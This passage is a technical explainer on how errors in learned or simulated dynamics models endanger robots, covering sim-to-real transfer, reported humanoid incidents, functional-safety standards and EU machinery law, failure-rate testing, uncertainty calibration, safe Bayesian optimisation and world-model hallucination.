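Suppose the balancing robot's command strength $b$ could be anything from 0.5 to 2. Under the rule $u_k = -\kappa x_k$, each step multiplies the lean by $1.2 - b\kappa$, and the robot is stable across the whole range if $\kappa$ is between 0.4 and 1.1. Worst-case recovery is fastest at $\kappa = 0.96$, where the lean shrinks by at least 28 per cent per step. A designer who knew $b$ exactly could choose $\kappa$ to remove the lean in a single step, so robustness to the whole range slows recovery.

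A wider range can make the problem impossible to solve. If $b$ could be as low as 0.1, $\kappa$ would have to be above 2 for the weakest robot and below 1.1 for the strongest, so no fixed value works for both. In practice, too much variation tends to produce conservative controllers, which Gao and colleagues give as a reason randomisation can hold back agile motion.

Randomisation also covers only the effects that the designer varies. Take a real robot with $b = 1.5$, well inside the range, whose commands act one step late. With $\kappa = 0.96$, its lean follows

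$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k - 1.44\,x_{k-1},$$

and its swings grow by 20 per cent per step. The controller was stable on every robot in the simulator and is unstable on this one. A designer can randomise the delay as well, but has to think of it first.

Some methods combine randomisation with a little learning on hardware. Hu and colleagues trained their walking controller in 1,000 randomised simulators and gave it an extra input, a short list of numbers that encodes each simulator's physics. They then found a list that worked reasonably well in all of the simulators and used it as the starting point on the real robot, where training changed only this list. The robot has fewer ways to go wrong than if training could change the whole controller, but it can adapt only within the kinds of variation that the simulators contained.

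Controllers trained in simulation can now work well on hardware without further training. In *ReLoco* (2026), the humanoid Tiangong 3.0 walked and ran outdoors this way for about ten minutes without falling. The researchers then kicked it 47 times while it was standing. It stayed up five times, and 34 times it fell and got up by itself with the controller still running. In the other eight cases, the hardware's protection system cut in immediately. These were deliberate tests of a finished controller, so the 34 falls don't show how often the robot would fall while learning. Ten minutes is also too short to establish a low fall rate.

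A robot can complete a task and still make harmful contact with its surroundings. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) tested simulation-trained walking controllers on real stairs. The standard controller completed 49 of 50 trips up and down, but the robot hit its lower legs on the stairs in 33 of the 50. A controller trained with a modified scheme completed all 50 trips without such a collision. The test does not show that errors in the simulator caused the collisions, since the standard controller may have hit the simulated stairs too.

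Training in simulation therefore prevents many early falls, but the first runs on hardware are still risky. Gao and colleagues had trained their controllers in a randomised simulator before the two G1 robots broke. In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), researchers checked every motion in simulation but still kept their G1 attached to a gantry. *SafeFall* (2025) trains the G1 to land on its sturdier parts when it falls.

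### The Unitree H1 incidents of 2025

Hanging a robot from a gantry can put it in a situation its controller has never encountered. In July 2025, a video showed a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a crane and thrashing its limbs until the apparatus crashed to the ground, narrowly missing people nearby. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the robot belonged to REK, which develops remotely piloted fighting robots. Cix Liv, who posted the video and works on REK's robots, blamed human error, explaining that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground."

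A full-body policy is a controller for all of the robot's joints at once. If this one had learned to balance only with the robot's feet on the floor, Liv's explanation fits what earlier sections describe. On the floor, the controller can correct a tilt by pushing against the ground. In the air, the same push moves the leg but hardly changes the body's tilt, so $b$ for that tilt is almost zero. The measured tilt remains, so the controller keeps pushing.

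For the legs, the error goes the other way, because they no longer carry any weight. Suppose a leg weighs 8 kg and is 0.8 m long. Its resistance to turning about the hip is about 1.7 kg m². A 47 kg body tipping over a planted foot, with its centre of mass 0.9 m up, has a resistance of about 38 kg m². The same torque would accelerate the hanging leg about 22 times as fast as it would tip the body. A correction that would steady a standing robot could drive a hanging leg to the end of its range of motion.

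The crane also pulls on the robot's body with a force the simulator may not have included. If no training run included a hanging robot, a robot that performs well on the floor may still fail when hanging from the crane.

This mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed. Nobody has independently verified the video, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt, perhaps partly because Liv asked people to share it so he could pay for repairs. In Liv's account, an operator also started the wrong program for the situation. This is compatible with a model error, since the operator ran a controller where its assumptions about the ground no longer held. Ngo describes the run as a test and does not mention data collection.

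The May 2025 incident also involved an H1 hanging from a crane and is easy to confuse with the July one, but there is no comparable explanation from the people who were there. Ngo places it in a Chinese factory. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?*, which appears to describe the same video, repeats a YouTube channel's claim that it happened at a public event. The article suggests that the tether at the robot's head may have disturbed its balance, making it react as if it were falling, or that people nearby may have started a program that did not run as expected. New Atlas had received no confirmation from Unitree. Neither report mentions data collection, and Liv's explanation of the July incident is not evidence about this one.

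### Other humanoid incidents

In another widely shared video, a Unitree G1 lost its balance during a performance in China and hit a man in the nose as it thrashed on the ground. Futurism reports that the man, apparently the robot's operator, had tried to catch it. Eren Chen, who says he works for the robotics company Booster Robotics, blamed training that makes the robot do whatever it takes to stand up again. The report includes no confirmation of this from Unitree. If Chen is right, the main fault was a training objective that did not account for people nearby, and a perfect dynamics model would not have protected the man. As far as the report shows, the robot was not collecting data.

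In September 2026, a humanoid at a live demonstration in China kicked towards its engineer twice and knocked the remote control out of his hands. According to Khaama Press, nobody was hurt, and neither the developers nor the authorities have announced a cause. Social media users suggested a software or control error. There is no report that the robot was collecting data.

Two robots crashed in August 2026 during practice for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, describes a video of a humanoid that sprinted past the finish line into a padded wall, fell and showered sparks from its hip. In the other video, a new Unitree robot failed to slow down in time and hit an electrical box. Landymore could not independently confirm the first video, although footage from several angles suggests that it is real.

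A team might record data during a practice run to improve a controller, but the report does not mention any recording. Both robots failed to stop in time, much like the cart with weak brakes. A late stop command or a sensor that missed the wall could also have produced the same footage. A video shows how a robot moved, but not which commands it received or what its controller predicted. Without those records, nobody can tell whether a wrong dynamics model caused the failures.

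## What makes these failures more serious in safety-critical systems?

A *safety-critical system* is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage. Its failures can be more serious than a research robot's even when its dynamics model is just as accurate. Lambert and colleagues' 27 g quadrotor crashed many times, but the damage was mostly to its own parts. A heavier machine that makes the same kind of error near people can do far more harm, and its operators may be unable to reset it or even switch it off safely.

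### No reset after a failed trial

The data-collection cycle requires another run. Data from the cart's crash at least improved the braking model for the next controller. If a crash wrecks the cart, the data can help only other carts, and no later improvement to the model can make up for a crash that kills someone.

If each run has a probability $p$ of causing irreversible damage, the chance of completing $n$ runs without it is $(1-p)^n$. Lambert and colleagues' quadrotor made about 120 flights. At $p$ = 5 per cent, a machine would have a 0.2 per cent chance of surviving that many. For a 99 per cent chance, $p$ could be no higher than about 1 in 12,000. If someone can repair the robot after each crash, a 5 per cent crash rate means about six repairs over the 120 flights, which many laboratories would accept.

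After the X-15-3 broke up, nobody could fly it again with different settings. The same is usually true of a spacecraft that damages itself in orbit, even if it carries no crew.

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Commission decides which kinds of machine need stricter assessment before sale. It must consider how reversible an injury would be, how many people it could affect, how long people spend near the hazard and whether they could avoid it.

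### People within reach

A humanoid 1.8 m tall with a mass of 47 kg has its centre of mass about 0.9 m above the floor when it stands and about 0.1 m above it when it lies flat. A fall lowers the centre of mass by 0.8 m and releases

$$mgh = 47 \times 9.81 \times 0.8 \approx 370\ \text{J}.$$

If the robot topples stiffly, like a pole, its head reaches the floor at about 7 m/s.

The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, is written for much gentler motion near people. *The new standards for industrial robots*, a guide from the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, says the standard requires a reduced-speed function that keeps the robot at or below 250 mm/s. At that speed, a 47 kg mass carries about 1.5 J, or 1/250 of the fall's energy.

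How badly a fall injures someone depends on which part of the robot hits them and how quickly it stops. If a person absorbed all 370 J over a distance of 5 cm, the average force would be 7,400 N, compared with 740 N over 50 cm. A bystander would usually absorb only part of the energy, though a hard edge can concentrate the force on a small area.

The standard therefore limits both force and pressure for robot arms that work without a fence. IBF Solutions explains that the standard also distinguishes contact that clamps a hand or arm from contact that pushes it away. A robot arm can stay within these limits by sensing contact and reducing its force. A falling humanoid presses down with up to its full weight of 460 N, even if its motors exert no force.

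Other robots monitor how close people are and stop before reaching them, using a braking distance that depends on the dynamics model. Suppose a cart moving at 2 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s are heading towards each other. The nominal model predicts that the cart will stop in 0.5 s and 0.5 m, while the person covers 0.8 m, so the controller brakes at a separation of 1.3 m. The real cart takes 0.8 s and 0.8 m to stop, and the person covers almost 1.3 m, so the controller should have braked at about 2.1 m. The stopping distance was wrong by 30 cm, but the separation was almost 80 cm too short.

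### Machines that cannot simply stop

Most machinery should stop when something goes wrong, because stopping is the safe response. The Machinery Regulation requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop, after which the machine must cut the energy supply to its actuators.

A drone in the air cannot stop safely by cutting its power. If the 1.3 kg quadrotor that Rao and colleagues tested lost power at a height of 10 m, it would hit the ground at up to 14 m/s with about 130 J of energy. A standing humanoid that loses power can fold at the knees and be on the floor in less than half a second. ISO, the international standards organisation, is planning a standard whose published scope covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

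The Machinery Regulation partly allows for this. A machine may keep its actuators powered during an operational stop if it monitors and maintains the stopped condition. It does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. Where necessary, an emergency stop may also trigger a protective movement, so a humanoid could crouch or sit down before its motors switch off.

Crouching, however, is a controlled motion, so if the robot is losing its balance because its dynamics model is wrong, a crouch that relies on the same model may fail too. Likewise, even with the X-15-3's adaptive controller switched off, Adams would still have had to fly the aircraft out of its dive.

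A sudden loss of power is even harder to handle, because the robot has no chance to crouch. Under the Machinery Regulation, an interruption of the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation, and no moving part may fall. A free-standing humanoid can hardly meet that requirement near people without support or backup power. Where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the regulation requires the design to come as close as possible.

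### One model in many robots

A manufacturer can copy a dynamics model to every robot it has sold, so an error in the model can make many robots fail at once. Suppose it has sold 1,000 robots, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any day. If the failures are independent, there is about one a day, and the chance of more than ten on the same day is about 1 in 100 million. Suppose instead that all the robots share a model that overestimates their grip on ice, and they work in a town where ice forms on one day in 1,000. The long-run average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 robots fail on the day ice forms.

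An average failure rate doesn't show whether robots fail independently or all at once. When failures are independent, the manufacturer can investigate one accident and correct the other robots before they fail. If ice forms and exposes the same model error across the fleet at once, there may be no time to do so. If the robots meet the dangerous condition at different times, using copies of one model becomes an advantage, because a correction can reach the whole fleet as quickly as the error did.

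Shared errors also weaken backup systems. If two computers check every command and their errors are independent, and each misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands, both will miss the same one only about once in a million. But if both use the same dynamics model, an error in that model can make them miss the same command, and the combined miss rate can be as high as 1 in 1,000.

Even a low failure rate can cause regular failures across a large fleet. If 10,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 20 million hours in total. At one dangerous failure per million hours, the fleet would have 20 dangerous failures a year.

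### How low must the failure rate be?

*Functional safety* is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working correctly. For example, a sensor might detect someone reaching towards a robot arm and trigger a circuit that stops the arm. IEC 61508 is the general standard for such electronic systems, and ISO 13849 applies the same idea to machinery. Both grade a protective function by how often it has a *dangerous failure*, one that leaves it unable to protect anyone. The grades are called safety integrity levels (SIL) in IEC 61508 and performance levels (PL) in ISO 13849.

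The table below shows roughly how the grades correspond for functions that a machine uses often or continuously. The last column gives default levels from ISO 10218:2025, as IBF Solutions reports them.

| Dangerous failures per million hours | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 | Example for industrial robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 | PL b | SIL 1 | most control functions of very weak robots |
| 1 to 3 | PL c | SIL 1 | emergency stop |
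| 0.1 to 1 | PL d | SIL 2 | protective stop, reduced speed |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | PL e | SIL 3 | none among the listed defaults |

A protective stop is automatic, while an emergency stop needs someone to press a button. The emergency stop may have a lower default because it serves as a backup. Designers can depart from the defaults only after a more thorough risk assessment.

The risks accepted in robot-learning papers are much higher. Nakka and colleagues planned with a risk of 5 per cent, and the strictest setting in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* allowed 10 per cent. A robot that performs 40-second runs back to back completes 90 an hour. If 5 per cent end in a collision, there are 4.5 collisions an hour, which is 4.5 million times the upper limit for a protective stop. Planning alone would meet that limit only if the risk per run were about 1 in 90 million.

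Adding clearance does not easily close the gap. Nakka and colleagues' formula for a spread of unknown shape gave a clearance of 4.4 standard deviations at a risk of 5 per cent, but it requires about 9,500 at 1 in 90 million. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, the robot would have to stay almost a kilometre from the wall. If the spread is bell-shaped, 56 cm is enough. The clearance needed depends almost entirely on how often very large errors occur, and a few hundred rollouts provide almost no information about that.

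However, the figures in the standards rate the protective function, while those in the learning papers give the risk of the planned motion. If a separate protective stop catches every dangerous motion while it works, a collision can happen only after the stop has failed. The robot then has at most about one collision per million hours before someone finds the fault, even if its learned controller attempts several dangerous motions an hour.

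This holds only if the stop works even when the learned model is wrong. If the stop triggers 0.5 m from the wall because the nominal model predicts that the cart can stop in that distance, a cart that needs 0.8 m will hit the wall. The sensor, circuit and brakes could all work as specified, so a calculation of component failures would not reveal the problem.

### Three million hours without a failure

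A manufacturer could try to prove a low failure rate by running the robot. The calculation is the same as for the ten-minute runs without damage. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a constant failure rate is below $\lambda$, the chance of seeing no failure in $T$ hours, $e^{-\lambda T}$, must be no more than 5 per cent, which gives

$$T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

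For a failure rate of one per million hours, $T$ is about 3 million hours, or 340 years for a single robot running day and night. A thousand identical robots could accumulate those hours in about four months. If one of them fails during the test, the total required rises to about 4.7 million hours.

A robot that meets the limit can easily fail this test. One with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22 per cent chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a robot would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

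Manufacturers of conventional protective systems avoid most of this testing. They calculate the hardware's failure rate from component data, allowing for duplicated parts and automatic self-checks. For design errors, including those in software, the standards rely on careful specification, review and testing. A learned dynamics model fits neither approach well, because it does not wear out as hardware does and nobody can check each of its thousands of weights against a written specification.

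Changing the model weakens earlier test evidence because the failure-free hours were recorded with the old version. If a robot retrains every night and works for 24 hours on each version, a day without failures shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the current version averages fewer than one dangerous failure every eight hours. To combine results from several days, the manufacturer would have to argue that the updates cannot make the robot more dangerous. It could instead test the update procedure. If 3,000 independent updates produce no dangerous version, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 updates do, but a single dangerous update may still reach the whole fleet.

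The evidence can also lose value even when the model stays the same. If a new job takes the robot into every risky state ten times as often, 3 million failure-free hours on the old job support an upper limit of only one failure per 100,000 hours on the new one. This is the covariate shift described earlier, with a density ratio of 10.

### Current standards and law

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, published in February, has one part for industrial robots and one for their installation. The previous edition applied the same performance level, PL d, to all safety-related control functions. The new edition sets a separate level for each function and adds a class for robots that can exert very little force.

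In September 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the European Commission's list of harmonised standards. Machines that follow a listed standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. But the list and the 2006 Machinery Directive it belongs to both expire on 20 January 2027, so the standards will probably need to be listed again under the Machinery Regulation for this presumption to continue.

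No finished ISO standard covers industrial robots that must balance actively. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. A planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable. By June 2026, ISO had started consulting on a committee draft. DIN, the German standards body, also lists a planned European version.

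The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid that performs in front of an audience. It also excludes drones and robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A second part, on installing and using balancing robots, is to follow.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and deals directly with machines that learn. It speaks of "self-evolving behaviour", and its requirements include the following:

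- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
- The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- Neither the machine nor an operator may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this explicitly includes the learning phase.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.

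The rules allow learning on hardware, but in effect they require the manufacturer to set limits in advance that hold whatever the machine learns. For example, a robot could refit its braking model every night if a separate speed limit kept every possible stopping distance acceptable, but it could not use the new model to raise that limit if doing so might endanger someone.

The regulation's rule for *substantial modifications* covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so the original risk assessment has to account for planned model updates. That is difficult if nobody yet knows what the model will learn, which is another reason to set fixed limits.

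Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. These records would give investigators information that videos of accidents lack.

An independent body must assess machine-learning components that have self-evolving behaviour and perform safety functions. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, applies this requirement to any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. The regulation's wording is narrower, so it may be unclear whether the requirement covers a neural network that stops learning before sale.

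It may also be unclear which functions count as safety functions. A learned model that only makes an arm faster probably does not perform one, but a humanoid's balance controller both lets the robot do its job and keeps it from falling on people. A manufacturer could call it an ordinary motion controller, while an assessor could argue that preventing falls is a protective measure. The regulation's definition does not mention balance, so the planned ISO standard may matter a good deal.

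Industry representatives have asked for a delay. They argue, according to IBF Solutions, that standards for the new cybersecurity requirements would arrive too late for the January 2027 start. The Commission's September 2026 decision still gives 20 January 2027 as the old directive's end date.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones some duties by removing machinery from the part of the EU's AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that until then, AI safety components in machinery will lack equivalent duties on matters such as data governance and quality management. This is true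 of those duties, but the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning machines still apply from January 2027.

### How dangerous are supervised tests?

Most of the data collection described so far took place under supervision, often in a laboratory. Failure rates set for machines that work near people are arguably irrelevant there. If nobody is within the robot's reach, 4.5 collisions an hour may damage a lot of hardware but injure no one.

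The objection is sound as long as the area is empty. If opening the gate stops the robot, safety depends on a simple switch instead of the learned controller. If the switch fails dangerously once per million hours, the chance of such a failure during 100 hours of testing is about 1 in 10,000, and someone would still have to walk in at the wrong moment to be hurt. A robot that works among people for 2,000 hours a year has far more opportunities to hurt someone.

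European law partly reflects this reasoning. The Machinery Regulation exempts machinery specially designed and built for research and temporary use in a laboratory. A mass-produced humanoid does not obviously qualify just because a laboratory buys it. The regulation also lets exhibitors show non-compliant machines, provided a sign makes the non-compliance clear and the exhibitors take adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations.

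But people often have to enter the area. Someone had to reset Kahn and colleagues' small car after every rollout. Each such reset of a heavy robot puts a person within its reach, and the robot is safe to approach only if something reliably prevents it from moving. People were also near the Unitree H1 when it thrashed on its crane in July 2025.

A supervisor with a stop button may be too slow. If it takes one second to notice the problem and press the button, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 2 m before it starts to brake. In the same second, a humanoid that loses power falls to the floor. The Machinery Regulation treats emergency stops as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

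A fence also does not protect the robot inside it, which matters if the robot is irreplaceable. Some learning has to happen outside the fence, because a test hall does not contain every floor, load and obstacle that a robot will meet at work. For example, a warehouse robot that refits its braking model every night gathers its data while operating around warehouse staff.

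## Can a robot tell where its model is wrong?

If the warehouse robot's software could detect when its braking model is unreliable, the robot could drive more slowly near people at those times. Many learned models estimate the error in each prediction. A planner can check this estimate before the robot moves, but the estimate depends on assumptions that may be wrong. The robot can also compare each prediction with real sensor measurements, but only after it has moved.

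An error estimate is *calibrated* if its bounds contain the true value as often as their stated probability implies. Out of 1,000 intervals stated at 95 per cent, about 950 should contain the true value. Engineers can check this on held-out data, but covariate shift can make this test misleading too. Suppose a drone's 95 per cent intervals hold 97 per cent of the time in open air and never near the ground. If 2 per cent of the test data come from near the ground, the intervals hold 95 per cent of the time overall and look calibrated. On a flight that spends 20 per cent of its time near the ground, they hold only 78 per cent of the time.

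### Three ways to estimate the error

A *Gaussian process* uses its kernel $k$ to compare a new state $x$ with the recorded ones. The variance of its prediction is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} k_x ,$$

where $k_x$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the recorded states, $K$ those among the recorded states, and $\lambda$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The first term is the uncertainty before any data arrive, and the second is the part that the data remove. The formula includes where the robot took its measurements but not what it measured. As long as the user keeps the kernel and the noise level fixed, a measurement that contradicts the prediction reduces the stated uncertainty just as much as one that confirms it.

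An *ensemble* is a set of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Where there is plenty of data, training pushes them towards the same predictions. Elsewhere they extrapolate differently, so their disagreement indicates a lack of data. Each network can also predict how much random noise to expect, which more data would not reduce. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Biased Dreams* that agreement indicates a reliable model only if the networks can represent the true dynamics. For the cart whose brakes act late, five models without a delay could all fit the same stopping test and then agree on the wrong predictions at every other speed.

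*Robust regression under covariate shift*, the method of Liu and colleagues, makes the uncertainty depend on where the robot plans to go next. It looks for the prediction that does best against the worst dynamics still compatible with the data. For bell-shaped predictions, the result has the form

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2(x)} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + 2\,\theta\, r(x), \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)},$$

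where $\sigma_0$ is a starting uncertainty that the user chooses, $\theta$ comes from training, and $r$ compares how often the old and new runs visit the state. Suppose $\sigma_0$ is 1 N and the uncertainty is 0.1 N in states that both visit equally often. In states that the new run visits ten times as often, it rises to 0.30 N, and in states without any data it returns to 1 N. It can never exceed $\sigma_0$, so if the user has set that number too low, the method will understate the uncertainty exactly where it has no data. The software also has to estimate $r$ from the recorded states, which adds another possible error.

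### The usual safety condition

Most methods that use these estimates require the true value $f(x)$ to lie within $\beta$ standard deviations of the prediction $\mu(x)$:

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad\text{for every state } x \text{ and at every time, with probability at least } 1-\delta .$$

A planner can then treat the worst value in this band as the truth. For Gaussian processes, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a computable $\beta$ that makes the condition hold. For $\lambda \le 1$ it can be written as

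$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I + K/\lambda\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

The number $R$ limits the typical size of the random noise. The number $B$ is an upper bound on the *norm* of $f$, which measures the function's size and roughness relative to the kernel. A function that changes quickly over distances the kernel treats as short has a large norm. If the user sets $B$ or $R$ too low, or chooses a kernel that does not suit $f$, the guarantee no longer applies.

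A common kernel is the squared-exponential one, $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/(2\ell^2)}$. Its *length scale* $\ell$ sets how far a measurement's influence reaches. With a single noise-free measurement at distance $d$, the variance formula reduces to

$$\sigma = \sqrt{1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}} .$$

At $d = 0.3$, this gives a standard deviation of 0.29 if the length scale is 1, but 0.80 if it is 0.3. If the user chooses 1 when the true length scale is 0.3, the band with $\beta = 2$ is ±0.59 when it should be ±1.59. The user can't detect this mistake from the single measurement. Software can fit the length scale to a larger data set, but if a drone records only the steady forces at 10 m, the fitted length scale will be too long for use near the ground.

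A band that is correct at each step can also fail over a whole run. If each of 50 bounds holds with 95 per cent probability, and their errors are independent, all 50 hold with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 per cent. To get 95 per cent for the whole run, each bound must hold with 99.9 per cent probability, which for bell-shaped errors means widening the band from 2 to 3.3 standard deviations. Errors at neighbouring steps are often similar, which makes the joint probability higher than 8 per cent, but it isn't safe to rely on this without measuring it.

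Experimenters often choose a much narrower band. Liu and colleagues allowed one standard deviation for the drone landing but only half of one for the pendulum. Even if the predicted bell curve were correct, the outcome would fall outside the pendulum's band 62 per cent of the time.

### When users guess the smoothness

Fiedler and colleagues examined how much these choices matter in *safe Bayesian optimisation*, a method for tuning a controller on a real machine. The unknown function here is the closed-loop performance of each controller setting, rather than the dynamics. A setting counts as safe if its performance stays above a threshold $h$. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from at least one setting known to be safe, then tries only settings whose predicted performance minus $\beta\sigma$ is above $h$. It also uses a limit on how steeply performance can change between settings.

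As far as they knew, every implementation had replaced the proven $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. To test the constant 2, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the proven $\beta$ is always above 10, and gave a Gaussian process 10,000 noisy data sets for each function. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases, though the results differed greatly between functions. The data covered only a quarter of the range on which they checked the band, so many of these failures may have been in regions without data.

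They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. In the table, a run is unsafe if the algorithm tried at least one setting that performed below the threshold. Final performance is scaled so that 0 per cent is the threshold and 100 per cent is the performance of the best possible setting.

| How the algorithm judges safety | Runs that could not start exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
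|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Proven $\beta$, norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Proven $\beta$, norm bound of 10 (correct) | 30% | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| Proven $\beta$, norm bound of 20 (too high) | 68% | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| Limits on slope and noise only | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 91% |

The worst function matters more than the average because an owner with one robot cannot tell beforehand whether it resembles the function with 2,862 unsafe runs in 10,000 or one with none. In the second row, the algorithm used the proven formula with a required failure probability of at most 1 per cent, but the wrong norm bound led to 1,338 unsafe runs on the worst function. Guessing a high bound avoids this but often stops the algorithm from exploring at all.

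A length scale four times too long also caused unsafe runs, even with the correct norm. It is unclear how many, because the paper reports 12.57 per cent across all runs but only 9.43 per cent (943 out of 10,000) for the worst function, and the overall rate cannot be higher than the worst function's rate.

An engineer usually knows how strong a motor is or how fast a joint can turn, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to convert such knowledge into a norm bound in realistic cases. Numerical methods generally give lower bounds on the norm, but safety requires an upper bound.

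### Replacing the guess with a slope limit

Their remedy, in the last row of the table, leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It needs only a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which limits how fast performance can change with the setting, and a limit $E$ on the measurement noise. After measuring performance $y$ at setting $x$, the algorithm adds every setting $x'$ that satisfies

$$y - E - L\,|x' - x| \ge h .$$

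The true performance at $x$ is at least $y - E$ and can fall by at most $L|x'-x|$ between $x$ and $x'$, so the performance at $x'$ is at least $y - E - L|x'-x|$. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but an error in that model can only slow the search.

The cart can use the same rule to find out how fast it may approach the wall if it always starts braking 0.9 m away. Performance is the distance left when the cart stops, and the threshold is zero. If the cart is guaranteed to decelerate at 2 m/s² or more, then up to 2 m/s the remaining distance shrinks by at most 1 m for each extra 1 m/s, so $L = 1$ in these units. The cart first runs at 1 m/s and stops 0.70 m from the wall, measured to within 2 cm. The remaining distance is therefore at least 0.68 m, which certifies speeds up to 1.68 m/s. A run at that speed leaves 0.34 m and certifies almost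 2.0 m/s, slightly more than the 1.9 m/s that the guaranteed deceleration would allow without any tests.

With $L = 0.5$, the first run would have certified 2.36 m/s. At that speed the cart needs 1.11 m to stop and hits the wall.

Someone therefore still has to supply a number, but engineers can interpret this one, a slope limit $L$. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation. However, a simulation can get the slope wrong for the same reasons that it gets the motion wrong, and estimating the slope on the robot requires test runs that must already be safe. The researchers did not test this difficulty in their experiments, because they calculated $L$ from the true functions and added 10 per cent. The functions were also artificial, with only one setting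 to tune in the experiments above.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep the norm but estimate it from data. Their software generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each and uses one of the largest as its estimate. By their formula, about 130 random functions are enough for the estimate to exceed the true norm with 95 per cent probability, at a confidence of 99 per cent.

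This guarantee assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. If the real function is rougher than nearly all the functions the software generates, the estimate will be too low, and a few smooth measurements won't reveal the error. Tokmak and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real inverted pendulum, and report better safety and performance than SafeOpt. The estimate is therefore a better guess than an arbitrary constant, but an engineer can check a slope limit more easily.

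### Models that predict from camera images

Many recent robots predict from camera images alone, without a list of joint angles and object positions. Their software compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a *world model* predicts how this list changes with each command. The model can predict a convincing future that is physically wrong, which researchers call hallucination. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. If the latent state no longer includes the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. By the time the obstacle reappears, the robot may be too close to stop.

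Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a large world model on 427 hours of video from simulated tasks and found three kinds of failure:

- The compression can lose or replace part of the scene. Shown an unfamiliar maze, a model may reproduce the positions of the agent and the goal correctly but put in the walls of a different maze.
- The prediction can ignore the command. For a cart, such a model would predict much the same future for braking and accelerating, and if most recorded drives ended safely, both would look safe.
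- Impossible events can appear as the prediction runs on. In the video game Pong, the ball jumped back into play after a point.

They attribute all three mainly to thin data coverage and propose signals that can detect them while the robot is running. One signal turns the predicted latent state into an image, compresses that image again and measures how much the latent state changed. Another measures how much the prediction still shifts in the last steps of its calculation. The third compares predictions that start from different random noise. On 9,000 held-out video sequences, all three signals tended to rise with the actual error. But those sequences had the same tasks and physics as the training data, so the test is weak evidence of how well the signals would work on a robot with worn brakes or a wet floor.

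*MEND* (2026) instead scores the predicted latent state patch by patch, without labelled errors. The software can then push suspicious patches towards valid states or save them for retraining. This could remove impossible scenes, though it may be less useful when the predicted scene is possible but not the one the command produces.

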